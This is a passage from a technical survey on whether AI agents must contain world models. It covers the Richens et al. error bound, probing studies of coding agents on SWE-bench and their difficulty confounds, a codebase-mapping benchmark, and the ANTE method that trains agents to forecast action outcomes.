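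The estimate is less precise for a less reliable agent. With δ = 0.5, the agent may pick the worse option whenever that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. In the table, this is the case at k = 2 and k = 3 but not at k = 1 or k = 4. The agent can therefore switch at k = 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate lies between 20% and 40%.

The procedure finds the true probability only because the agent is good at its goals. Richens and colleagues also consider an agent that plans well by its own model, which may be wrong. The same procedure recovers that model, with the same limit on the error.

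### The error bound

The theorem limits the difference between the estimate P̂ₛₛ′(a) and the true probability:

|P̂ₛₛ′(a) − Pₛₛ′(a)| ≤ √[ 2Pₛₛ′(a)(1 − Pₛₛ′(a)) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Here n is the maximum goal depth, which must be greater than 1. Each try uses two sub-goals, one for reaching the state and acting and one for the outcome. The first action adds one more sub-goal, so ten tries make a goal of depth 21.

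If a transition has a true probability of 0.2 and the agent has δ = 0.1, the error at depth 11, which allows five tries, can be as large as 0.19, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.39. At depth 101, which allows fifty tries, the maximum error falls to 0.06. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, would need depth 901 for the same precision. Richens and colleagues conclude that even an agent that fails often must have learned an accurate model if it meets the condition for long enough goals. They also show that when δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, in proportion to δ/√n plus a term in 1/n.

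The error limit is loose for rare events. For a transition with a probability of one in a thousand, the same agent at depth 101 could be off by 0.0047, nearly five times the probability, so it could meet the condition and still act as if the event never happened. Bringing the error limit down to half the event's probability would take a depth of about 8,900. A company would want an agent to know about rare events such as a small chance of paying a customer twice.

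### Agents that look one step ahead

The depth of an agent's goals matters because an agent with only immediate goals can succeed with very little knowledge of its environment. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is optimal for every next-step goal, its choices can't be used to put limits on any individual transition probability.

The argument uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. If two commands are equally likely to fix a server, choosing either is optimal, whether that probability is 1% or 99%. We therefore can't infer the probability from the agent's choice. In the ten-run example, by contrast, changing k makes the agent compare different totals, and those comparisons depend on the probability.

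### The experiments

Richens and colleagues tried the extraction in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes from any state. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of training, and then queried them with goals of different depths. The querying program used simpler goals than the proof, with weaker error guarantees. These were some of the average errors in the recovered probabilities:

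| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

None of the agents met the theorem's condition. At every depth there were goals with δ = 1, and the bound guarantees nothing for such agents. The extraction still worked because the agents' average failure rate was low. The error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed within 4%.

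Deeper questions eventually stopped reducing the error, and a rough calculation suggests why. With 10,000 random steps spread over 100 state-action pairs, an agent tries each pair about 100 times. Estimating a 20% chance from 100 tries gives an average error of about 0.03, which is close to the error that remained. By that point the program was probably recovering the agent's model almost perfectly, with the remaining error coming from inaccuracies in the model itself.

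But the researchers built an explicit model into each of these agents. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its training steps and planned with them, although the querying program saw only the agent's choices. The experiment is good evidence that the procedure can recover a built-in model, but it is no evidence that a language model, which has no such component, contains a model of its environment.

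### Changing environments and single goals

In an earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that keeps choosing well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. Such a model represents which variables cause which, so it can predict what happens when someone sets one of them directly. A survey, *Math for AI safety* (2026), contrasts such an agent with a thermostat, which keeps a room at the right temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay the same. If an electrician wired the heater's switch to the air conditioner, the thermostat would make a cold room colder.

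The proof assumes that the agent knows which change has happened. Richens and Everitt mix different changes in varying proportions and find the mixture at which the agent's best choice switches. The later procedure similarly looks for a switch as k rises. The recovered model has no error if the agent is optimal, and when the agent's losses are small, the error grows in proportion to them.

The 2024 theorem covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not affect the environment, such as classifying images, so it does not apply to editing a payment system. The 2025 theorem covers actions that change the environment, but it guarantees less causal knowledge. An agent might know how each of its own actions changes a shop's delivery times and orders, yet not know whether slow deliveries cause orders to fall. It could still plan its actions well, but it would have trouble predicting the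 effect of a new courier.

An agent with only one goal may need much less knowledge. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers a policy that earns the most possible reward under a single reward function. It shows that learning this policy gives someone with no prior knowledge of the environment exactly n log m bits of information about it, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full description of it needs 1,900 separate probabilities.

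Harwood and colleagues also object that the goals in the 2025 proof feel unnatural, and few companies would ask an agent to repeat one transition fifty times and count the results. Ordinary business decisions can still reveal a forecast in a similar way. A café that stocks 30 sandwiches instead of 50 is acting on an estimate of how many it will sell. But an agent that only has to maximise a bank balance is closer to the single-reward case, and doing that well doesn't require a model of everything the company does.

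Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* that an agent that reliably achieves a set of intended results must be able to predict the transitions that produce them, but not necessarily any others. They consider it inefficient and inaccurate to use a language model as a full world model in a search. In simulated tabletop robotics, they restricted the model's predictions to actions likely to have their intended effect, which left fewer options to search and earned higher rewards.

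### When part of the state is hidden

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent sees the full state. Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables, and two papers from 2026 address that question.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to partly hidden environments and to agents that choose partly at random. For random choices, δ must be below one half. Otherwise an agent could toss a coin between A and B every time and still reach at least half of the best success rate, while its choices revealed nothing about the environment. The limit on the error is also looser. For a true probability of 0.2, δ = 0.1 and fifty tries, it is about 0.10 instead of 0.06. For agents that don't choose at random, Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternative sequences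 are enough.

The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. With no deadline, an agent that wanders at random will eventually complete all the tries, and only its first choice requires any knowledge. The result fails if the goals refer to observations instead. If every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal for those goals without knowing any of the transition probabilities.

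In the refund request, "the company's ledger stays correct" is a goal about the true state, while "the tests I can run all pass" is a goal about observations. An agent could be excellent at every goal about observations and still know nothing about the accounting department's nightly job.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) concerns agents that predict observations, and requires them to perform well only on average. The agent bets on whether a certain event will follow a certain series of actions. Nayebi proves that if the right bets after two histories are confident and opposite, an agent with low average losses must remember what distinguishes the two histories.

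Suppose two agents have just seen the same passing test run, but one read earlier that accounting uses the refund mark and the other read that nobody does. If they deploy the same edit, the chance of a ledger error by morning is 90% for the first and 10% for the second. An agent that remembers what it read can bet on whether the error will occur and win 90% of the time in either situation. An agent that forgets has to make the same bet in both, so it wins 50% of the time on average, or about 44% less often.

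That loss affects the agent's score only if the evaluation includes such bets. If one bet in a hundred concerns the ledger and forgetting the notes does no other harm, the agent loses less than half a percent overall. Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. A high average score on software tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent keeps track of hidden dependencies, unless many of the tasks involve them.

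Simple bets also show only whether the agent considers an event more or less than 50% likely. To find the probability the agent assigns, Nayebi offers it a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, then varies the odds.

### Repositories and companies

Real software projects and businesses violate most of the assumptions in the 2025 proof. The proof assumes that the agent can return to the same state as often as necessary, which is impossible after an irreversible action. It also assumes fixed transition probabilities, but colleagues change the code, suppliers change their terms and competitors respond to a new price. If the probabilities drift during the tries, the point at which the agent switches can reveal at best something like their average.

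The number of states is another obstacle to using the procedure in practice. A system with 30 independent yes-or-no settings has over a billion states, and the extraction recovers one transition at a time. A useful version would have to group states, and someone would have to decide which differences between them matter.

The performance condition is even harder to establish, and nobody has shown that a language model satisfies it for all goals up to some useful depth. An agent could resolve nearly every issue in SWE-bench Verified and still fail completely at some other goal, which would make δ equal to 1. However, Richens and colleagues note that their proof uses only a small set of simple goals. Their experiment and Nayebi's theorem also suggest that good average performance on the right set may be enough. Researchers could therefore offer a coding agent a few hundred choices about one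 well-defined part of a system and check which probabilities it acts on.

Even if an agent met the condition, its model might not be explicit or easy to read. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy determines the transition probabilities, but they say this does not show that the agent uses a model to plan. A look-up table with a good first action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem as well as a simulator would. The result therefore doesn't settle the dispute over whether language models retrieve stored answers or simulate the environment. It also doesn't guarantee that a linear probe would find these probabilities in a network's activations.

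The conference proceedings published the paper as *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), which could suggest that an agent must consult a model to act. The later version replaced "need" with the more accurate "contain" and lists Alexis Bellot as a fourth author. The central claim did not change, and the conference poster already gave the same error bound, result for one-step agents and experiment. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a language model trained to simulate environments for agents, cites the theorem as establishing that general-purpose agents need world models. That broad summary is fair for agents that meet the theorem's condition, but the theorem doesn't show that any existing language model meets it.

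*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that a world model guides the agent and derives bounds on its behaviour in environments where nobody has observed it. Behavioural data alone cannot narrow these bounds further. A company that has watched an agent work on one payment system can therefore draw only limited conclusions about how it will behave on another.

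The theorem may be more useful for finding an agent's limits. In an environment that fits the assumptions, if an agent's choices imply a transition probability that is wrong by more than the bound allows, the agent must fall short of the required performance on at least one goal. Richens and colleagues similarly conclude that where nobody can learn an accurate model in advance, an agent isn't guaranteed to succeed at long tasks. It will therefore have to learn some of what it needs while working, and it can learn only as fast as the environment responds. For example, a job that runs once a night gives it one observation a day.

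## What coding agents represent about the program they are editing

Two studies from 2026 directly investigated what particular coding agents represent internally, which the theorem about general agents cannot show. One trained probes on the activations of agents fixing real software issues, and the other told agents to write down a map of an unfamiliar codebase as they explored it.

### A robot and five commands

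Jin and Rinard (2023) had already probed a code model in a much simpler setting. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, they trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on programs in Karel, a teaching language. The programs used five commands, which move and turn a robot on a grid and make it pick up or put down markers. Each training example contained five pairs of grids, showing the world before and after the program ran, followed by the program. The examples never included the grids from partway through a run. After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new examples.

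The team then probed the activations at each command for the direction the robot faced, its distance and direction from its starting square, and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. A linear probe averaged 63.2% accuracy on these facts, and a small two-layer network averaged 82.3%.

Mitchell's early doubt about the Othello probes applies here too, since a powerful probe might calculate the robot's position from a stored list of commands. To test this, Jin and Rinard gave the commands new meanings, so that "turn right", for example, moved the robot forward. They re-ran the programs and trained new probes to recover the new positions from the old activations. If the activations held only the list of commands, the new positions should have been about as easy to recover as the old ones. Instead, the two-layer probe's accuracy fell to 76.1%. The network therefore represented something about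 the robot's real state, but the probe must have calculated much of the answer itself, because it still reached 76.1% under meanings the network had never learned.

They also used probes to predict the robot's state after commands that the network had not yet written, and compared the results with assuming that the state would not change. One command ahead, this assumption was right 83.9% of the time and the best probe 79.2%. Two commands ahead, the probe was slightly better, at 77.3% against 75.6%. This is only slight evidence that the network represents future states, though it would have seemed strong if the probes had been compared only with guessing.

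### Probing agents at work on real issues

*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) applied linear probes to agents working in real repositories. The agents were two medium-sized open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, running in a simple harness called mini-swe-agent. The tasks were all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and 731 from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that covers several programming languages. Each model attempted each task up to ten times, for a total of 22,714 runs with a median length of 52 steps.

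After every edit, the team saved the program and checked four properties:

- whether it parsed or compiled
- whether it passed the benchmark's tests
- whether it failed fewer tests than at the start of the task
- whether it failed any test that had passed at the start

The team used the results to label everything the model generated until its next edit. They recorded activations at every fifth token, from the outputs of five of the network's layers, and trained a separate probe for each combination of property and layer. They tested the probes on tasks absent from the training data.

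The measure of success was the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen moment when the code passes its tests than to a randomly chosen moment when it does not, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, the AUC doesn't reward a probe for always giving the most common answer. This matters because more than 92% of the labels in SWE-bench Verified record that the code parses.

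These were the AUCs at the best layer:

| Property | Laguna, Verified | Qwen, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses or compiles | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Passes its tests | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Fails fewer tests than at the start | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Breaks a test that had passed | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

When Silva and colleagues trained the probes on randomly shuffled labels, the AUC fell to 0.50–0.51. The signal for passing the tests was weakest after the first layer and strongest in the middle layers. Probes for passing the tests also worked on the benchmark they had not been trained on, with AUCs of about 0.65 to 0.78.

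The team then trained probes to predict the label up to 50 steps ahead. They left out the last 50 steps of each run so that every distance used the same moments. With Laguna, the AUC for predicting whether the tests pass started at about 0.77 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.82 on SWE-Bench Pro. It fell to about 0.55 and 0.65 at 25 steps ahead, then levelled off, ending at about 0.52 and 0.60. Silva and colleagues call how far ahead the probes can predict the agent's "latent programming horizon" and put it at roughly 25 steps. They conclude that agents represent programs well before writing them.

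### Other explanations for the signal

The control with shuffled labels shows that the probes were not just fitting noise, and the test on new tasks shows that they had not just memorised which tasks end well. But the probes could still have picked up a signal that only correlates with the right label.

One such signal is how far the run has progressed. Every task starts with failing tests, so the code is always labeled as failing until the agent's first edit. A probe could score well just by detecting whether the agent had edited anything yet. Suppose half of the recorded moments come before the first edit, a quarter come after it with passing code, and a quarter come after it with failing code. This probe would rank a passing moment above two-thirds of the non-passing ones and tie with the rest, so its AUC would be 2/3 + (1/2 × 1/3) = 0.83. The real proportions may be very different. Silva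 and colleagues give no separate results for moments after the first edit, so readers can't tell how much this shortcut contributed.

The parsing result on SWE-Bench Pro may also have a superficial cause. Laguna's probe had an AUC of 0.76 after the first layer, which has done very little processing, and only 0.78 at its best. If some programming languages produce compile errors more often than others, a probe could do fairly well by detecting the language alone.

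Another problem with the look-ahead result is that labels seldom change. The runs had a median of two edits, and 38% had at most one. If two edits fall at random points in a 52-step run, a given ten-step stretch contains neither about 65% of the time. The label ten steps ahead is then the same as the present label, so predicting it requires no foresight. An edit also leaves the label unchanged if the tests were failing before and still fail. The runs in the look-ahead test were longer than average and probably had more edits, so the problem may be smaller there. Still, the study compared its look-ahead probes only with chance, not with the no-change rule that Jin and Rinard used. A fairer test would score only the moments shortly before a label changes.

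The curve may level off because the probe is detecting the difficulty of the task. Difficulty is the same at every step, so a probe that detected it would stay somewhat above chance however far ahead it predicted. If the probe were detecting plans for particular edits, its advantage should keep shrinking with distance. Unchanging labels do not explain why the curve levels off.

There is good evidence that a model's activations reveal how hard a problem is. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) recorded a small Qwen model's activations on 444 programming problems before it had written any code. A linear probe predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass, with an AUC of 0.88, or 0.84 after removing the effect of prompt length. Since no program existed yet, the probe was most likely detecting how hard the problem was for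 that model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that a linear probe can also predict how hard people find a problem, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. According to *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), most studies that predict the outcome of a model's reasoning from its activations do not control for difficulty.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on the SWE-bench Verified runs from the programming-horizons study. It illustrates the problem with two issues from Django, a Python web framework. An agent solved the easier issue in nine of ten attempts and the harder one in one of ten. A predictor could give every attempt at the easier issue a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the harder one 0.9, without looking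 at any of the runs. Of the 100 possible pairs of a failed and a successful attempt, it would rank 81 correctly, tie on 18 and get one wrong. Its AUC would be 0.90 across the two issues but exactly 0.5 within either one.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained linear probes to predict a run's final outcome from the agent's activations after one, three, five and ten turns. They compared only attempts by the same model at the same task, because such pairs make up only about 0.07% of those behind an ordinary AUC in Laguna's runs. This same-task AUC averaged 0.509 for Qwen and 0.513 for Laguna, where 0.5 is chance. The method worked, since it perfectly recovered a planted signal. The Laguna data were enough to rule out an AUC of about 0.55 or more, but not a weaker signal such as 0.53.

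Probes of the activations could still identify the repository almost perfectly and estimate the length of the run. When the team pooled all of Laguna's tasks, three simple measures of how long the run had been so far predicted the outcome better than the best activation probe. Within a single task, those measures predicted it no better than chance.

This is strong evidence against treating the 25-step horizon as foresight about particular edits. It is weaker evidence about how agents represent the current program, because the new probes predicted the final result from only the first ten turns, when an agent may not have changed anything yet. Signs of failure also became clearer later in the same runs. A predictor based on the agent's visible behaviour was near chance early on but reached 0.656 once it had the complete run.

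Neither paper reports a within-task score for the probes of the current program. Researchers could calculate one from the existing runs, because each model attempted each task up to ten times. They could compare moments shortly after an edit in different attempts at the same task, some with working code and some without. Without that comparison, the AUC of 0.83 shows that something in the activations correlates with correct code, but not that the agent tracks whether its latest edit worked.

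To benefit from stopping failing runs early, a company would need a much stronger signal than these early probes provide. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed Laguna's recorded runs with a limited token budget, early stopping increased the number of tasks solved only once the within-task AUC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. Failures may also become harder to predict as agents improve. In another set of runs with 17 models, a predictor based on behaviour had an AUC of 0.83 for the weakest model but was slightly worse than chance for the two strongest.

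### Changing the activations

Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their probes do not show that the agent uses the information. They did not edit the activations to see whether the agent's behaviour changed, as researchers had done with Othello. The closest experiments of this kind on code involve models that complete a single piece of code, without a repository or a series of actions.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tahimic and Cheng, 2025) studied Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google, on short Python problems. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate directions, to find a direction associated with correct answers. Adding this direction while the model wrote code fixed 4% of the functions it had got wrong but broke 15% of those it had got right. Removing the direction broke 84% of the correct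 functions, while removing an unrelated direction broke 19%. This does not prove that the model relies on a representation of correctness, because the altered model tended to output only comments or nothing, so it may have needed the direction to write any code, right or wrong.

A data type specifies what a variable holds, such as a number or text. In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2025) began with programs for which a model predicted a missing type correctly. They renamed variables and types or removed other type labels until the model made a mistake, although the correct answer had not changed. They then calculated the average difference between the model's activations for the original and altered programs. Adding this difference to the activations for new altered programs corrected 50% to 60% of the mistakes in TypeScript.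 The correction calculated from TypeScript also helped with Python. The models had evidently learned a general way of working out types, but superficial changes could stop them from using it.

Researchers have also steered coding agents with TACT, a method that adjusts activations, but to reduce overthinking and excessive action. *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (2026), which builds on TACT, reports that TACT helped a Qwen agent resolve tasks on the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. This result doesn't show whether the agent uses an internal estimate of its program's correctness. To find out, researchers could push the activations towards "tests fail" just after a correct edit and see whether the agent keeps working when it would otherwise have submitted its fix.

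### Asking agents to write down a map

Sapunov (2026), in *Theory of Code Space*, used a method that needs no access to activations. The benchmark generates Python codebases of 27 to 30 files that pass data through a series of processing stages. Many files have names such as "mod_a.py" that don't reveal what they do. The agent has 20 actions, too few to open every file. With each action, it can open a file, search for text or look up short descriptions of functions. After every three actions, it must write out what it currently believes about the codebase in a fixed format.

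Most of the score depends on a dependency graph, in which each link shows that one file depends on another. About 67% of the links are imports, where a line of code loads another file by name. Another 17% are calls, where one file runs a function defined in another. Registry links make up 9%, where the program looks up a file's name in a settings file and loads it while running, so no import line mentions it. The other 7% are data-flow links, where one file's output becomes another's input. These most closely match the refund example, in which accounting's nightly job depended on the payments system only through its data.

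A reported link counts as correct only if it names the right two files and the right kind of link. Precision P is the share of reported links that are correct, and recall R is the share of real links that the agent reported. The main score combines the two:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Sapunov compared six language models with three simple programs that followed fixed rules. The percentages below are recall for each kind of link.

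| Explorer | F1 | Imports | Calls | Registry | Data flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.68 | 69% | 15% | 100% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.66 | 56% | 15% | 100% | 0% |
| Program that opens settings files first | 0.58 | 58% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Program that opens files at random | 0.54 | 55% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 47% | 18% | 37% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.32 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
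| Program that follows imports | 0.29 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.24 | 12% | 8% | 53% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.15 | 11% | 0% | 5% | 0% |

The two best models scored only about ten points higher than a program that reads settings files and follows imports. Claude's map had few errors (0.98 precision) but left out half of the links. Only two models reported any data-flow links. The three codebases contained just 16 of these, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found eight (50%).

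GPT-5.3-Codex scored higher when it chose which files to open (0.68) than when it received the whole codebase at once (0.46), while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower when it chose (0.47) than when it received everything (0.70). Both models scored higher when the benchmark picked the most connected files for them than when they chose for themselves, so both could have chosen better.

The benchmark distinguishes three abilities: building a map, revising it when the code changes, and using it to complete an engineering task. This study measured only the first. The partial-refund job would require all three, because the agent's first edit would make its map out of date. A high score would therefore not show that an agent could predict which programs its edit would break.

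The study is also small, with one run per model on each of three codebases that share one design, and Sapunov calls the results preliminary. The models are from early 2026 or before, and their successors may well do better.

### Knowing, reporting and using

Some of the low scores probably reflect how the models reported what they knew. With an earlier version of the instructions, every model scored zero for identifying design rules, such as a ban on one file importing another directly. After Sapunov added definitions and worked examples, Claude's F1 on these rules was 0.78 under lenient matching. Gemini 2.5 Flash reported 40 false links in one analysis, but only two were entirely invented. The most common mistake was to report both an import and a call where the answer key listed only one.

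Gemini 2.5 Pro omitted 12 correct links that it had included in its previous map. It may have forgotten them, or, as Sapunov suggests, it may have been summarising from scratch each time instead of updating the previous map. Gemini 2.5 Flash never dropped a correct link.

Writing the map also affected what the agent knew later. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.68 when its earlier maps stayed in its context and 0.54 when it wrote only a final one. It scored 0.46 when it wrote the intermediate maps but the harness removed them. So the map both measured the agent's beliefs and helped maintain them. This is useful to companies because they can have an agent keep such notes without retraining the model.

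A probe can find information that the agent never uses, while a written map can omit information that the agent has. Probes also require access to a model's activations, and each one tests only for something the researchers chose beforehand. A written map can describe a whole system, and any model that can write text can produce one, but its contents depend heavily on the instructions the model is given.

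Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used both methods on gpt-oss-20b in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. The model had to find a key and unlock a door on a small grid that it could see in full. In three examples of failure, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. Probes located the agent to within one square 96% of the time before it reasoned and 61% afterwards. Yet its actions fitted its estimated beliefs and preferences better after reasoning. So a drop in probe accuracy does not necessarily mean that an agent is acting on worse information.

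Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the agent's decisions. At least in this model, replacing the agent's written reasoning with reasoning from another decision strongly affected which way it moved, while editing the representation that the probes had found in its activations had little effect.

Neither the probes nor the maps test whether a coding agent can predict what a particular action will do. Testing this requires the agent to write a forecast before each action.

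## ANTE: training a coding agent to predict the result of each action

A coding agent can write a forecast before each action. The terminal's next output usually shows whether the forecast was right, so developers can use it to train the agent to predict better. Standard reinforcement learning makes little use of this information. The agent attempts a task, hidden tests check whether it succeeded, and training makes every action in a successful attempt more likely, including mistakes the agent later repaired.

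Researchers had already trained models on the results of running code. Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025), in *CWM*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to predict how each line of Python changes a program's variables and how a terminal responds to an agent's commands. After further training, this Code World Model resolved 53.9% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt at each. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, used reinforcement learning while also training the agent to predict the text the terminal returned. Qwen3-14B trained this way solved 10.79% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 5.17% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

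*ANTE*, short for "Anticipate, Then Execute" (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), introduced a method that makes the agent commit to a forecast before it acts. Neither of the two methods above does this.

### What the agent writes

In the paper's opening example, one of a repository's 242 tests fails because of a date-parsing problem. An ordinary agent changes the output of parse(), sees the failing test pass, and submits the change. But three other parts of the program call parse(), and a neighbouring test now fails. An agent that keeps a written memory of its earlier steps makes the same mistake, because the memory covers only what has already happened. The ANTE agent forecasts that changing the output would fix the failing test but break the callers, while adding a default value would make all 242 tests pass. It adds the default value, and the full set of tests confirms the forecast.

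This example illustrates the intended behaviour. The forecasts that ANTE actually scores contain much less detail. Before each action, the agent writes out its reasoning and then a short block with four entries:

- a one-sentence summary of what it has established and what is still broken
- a forecast of the check's result: pass, fail or no clear result
- a forecast of whether the command will run without crashing
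- a decision to trust the forecast or abstain

The agent then carries out the action whether it trusts its forecast or abstains. Trusting means standing by the forecast, which may be a confident forecast of failure, while abstaining means waiting for the real result. A program reads the result from the output, so no person or second model has to judge the forecast.

Forecasts of pass or fail apply only to actions that run a check, such as a test or a script that reproduces the bug. For an edit, the correct entry is always "no clear result". So when the agent changes parse(), the scored forecast covers only whether the editing command will work. Running their tests can check a forecast about the functions that call parse(), but only after the agent has made the edit. If the agent compares two possible edits beforehand, it does so in its free-form reasoning, which nothing checks.

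### Turning forecasts into rewards

Training starts with imitation. Stronger language models solved thousands of repository tasks, and Ge and colleagues kept 12,500 successful runs. They inserted a block before every action and filled in its forecast using the result that followed. This teaches the model the format but not when to trust its forecasts, because every check in the data is labeled "abstain".

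In the reinforcement learning that follows, the agent attempts each task eight times. The reward for an attempt is 1 if the hidden tests pass and 0 if they don't, with small adjustments for format and length. Each attempt's credit is its reward minus the average reward over the eight attempts. A separate loss trains the agent's forecasts. This loss is −ln q(y), where q(y) is the probability the agent gave to the result y that occurred. If the agent gave a 90% probability that a test would pass, the loss is 0.11 if the test passes and 2.30 if it fails.

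The agent also earns or loses a little for its decision whenever a check gives a clear result:

| Decision | What happened | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Forecast correct, command ran cleanly | +0.05 |
| Trust | Forecast correct, command crashed as predicted | 0 |
| Trust | Forecast wrong | −0.0625 |
| Abstain | Anything | −0.02 |

For commands that run cleanly, trusting a forecast that is right with probability q gives an average reward of 0.05q − 0.0625(1 − q), which is positive once q exceeds about 56%. But abstaining gives a reward of −0.02, so trusting is the better choice once q exceeds about 38%, and even a coin toss between pass and fail would justify it. The share of forecasts that the agent trusted doubled during training, but these rewards would encourage that even if the forecasts were poor. The remaining abstentions were concentrated on the steps where the agent was least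 certain, which is a better sign that it learned caution.

A procedure called Belief-Anchored Policy Optimization (BAPO) turns these small rewards into credit for individual steps. For each check, it adds up the decision rewards from that step to the end of the attempt, giving a total W. It then compares W with the totals at other steps, in any of the attempts at the task, where the agent made the same forecast:

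S = W − ½(V + Q)

V is the average total over all steps with that forecast, and Q is the average over the subset of those steps where the agent also made the same decision. In the paper's worked example, which has three attempts instead of eight, the agent correctly forecasts a failing check, trusts the forecast, and later abstains once, so W is 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03. With V = −0.019 and Q = 0.009, the step's extra credit S is 0.035. BAPO rescales this to about 0.31 and adds it to the 0.67 that every step gets because the attempt solved the task.

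This extra credit rewards the agent for being right about a check, not for writing a better fix. Training applies the credit to the step's reasoning and action as well as to the decision, so it can improve the agent's edits only indirectly.

### How forecast errors limit the loss from a wrong choice

Ge and colleagues also prove a bound on how much an agent can lose by choosing among possible actions according to its own forecasts. Let pₖ(y) be the true probability that action k leads to result y, and qₖ(y) the probability the agent assigns to it. Each result has a score between 0 and U, and v(k) is the true average score of action k. Call the action with the highest true average k*, and the one that looks best by the agent's forecasts k̂. Then

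v(k*) − v(k̂) ≤ U × [ √(δ(k*)/2) + √(δ(k̂)/2) ]

The left side is the loss from choosing k̂ instead of k*. The forecast error δ(k) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum over all results y of pₖ(y) ln[pₖ(y)/qₖ(y)]. It is zero when the agent's probabilities are exactly right.

Suppose the agent is choosing between the two date-parsing fixes. A result scores 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise, so U = 1. The probabilities here are invented:

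| Edit | True chance that all tests pass | Agent's forecast | Forecast error δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the output of parse() | 20% | 60% | 0.335 |
| Add a default value | 90% | 50% | 0.368 |

The agent chooses to change the output and loses 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.70. The bound on this loss is 0.41 + 0.43 = 0.84. It holds because an agent can prefer the worse edit only if it overrates that edit, underrates the better one, or both, and Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits each forecast's error to √(δ/2). Here each forecast is off by 0.40. If the forecasts were 25% and 85% instead, the bound would fall to 0.13, and the agent would choose correctly and lose nothing.

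The bound holds for any forecaster, but it covers one choice rather than a whole task. It is also informative only when the errors are fairly small. For example, δ is infinite if the agent gives zero probability to something that can happen. Finally, the bound assumes that the agent compares several actions, whereas an ANTE agent normally drafts one action and carries it out.

### Results against matched agents

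According to the paper's abstract, ANTE raised Qwen3-32B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 25.0% to 57.2%. The 25.0% is the model's score before any of this training, so the 32-point gain includes what it learned by imitating stronger models. An agent trained by imitation alone, without forecasts, scored 45.8%.

A fairer comparison is with agents that had the same training tasks and the same kind of reinforcement learning. Ge and colleagues trained one agent without any block and another that wrote only the summary, as a memory of the past. The imitation data for all of them used the same recorded actions. A further version wrote forecasts and trained on the prediction loss, but had no decision rewards or step-level credit. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

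| Agent | SWE-bench Verified, 7B | 14B | 32B | Terminal-Bench 2.0, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 24.4 | 41.8 | 51.0 | 18.0 |
| Memory of the past | 25.2 | 43.4 | 52.4 | 20.2 |
| Forecasts, no step-level credit | 25.4 | 43.6 | 54.2 | 22.5 |
| Full ANTE | 27.2 | 46.2 | 57.2 | 24.7 |

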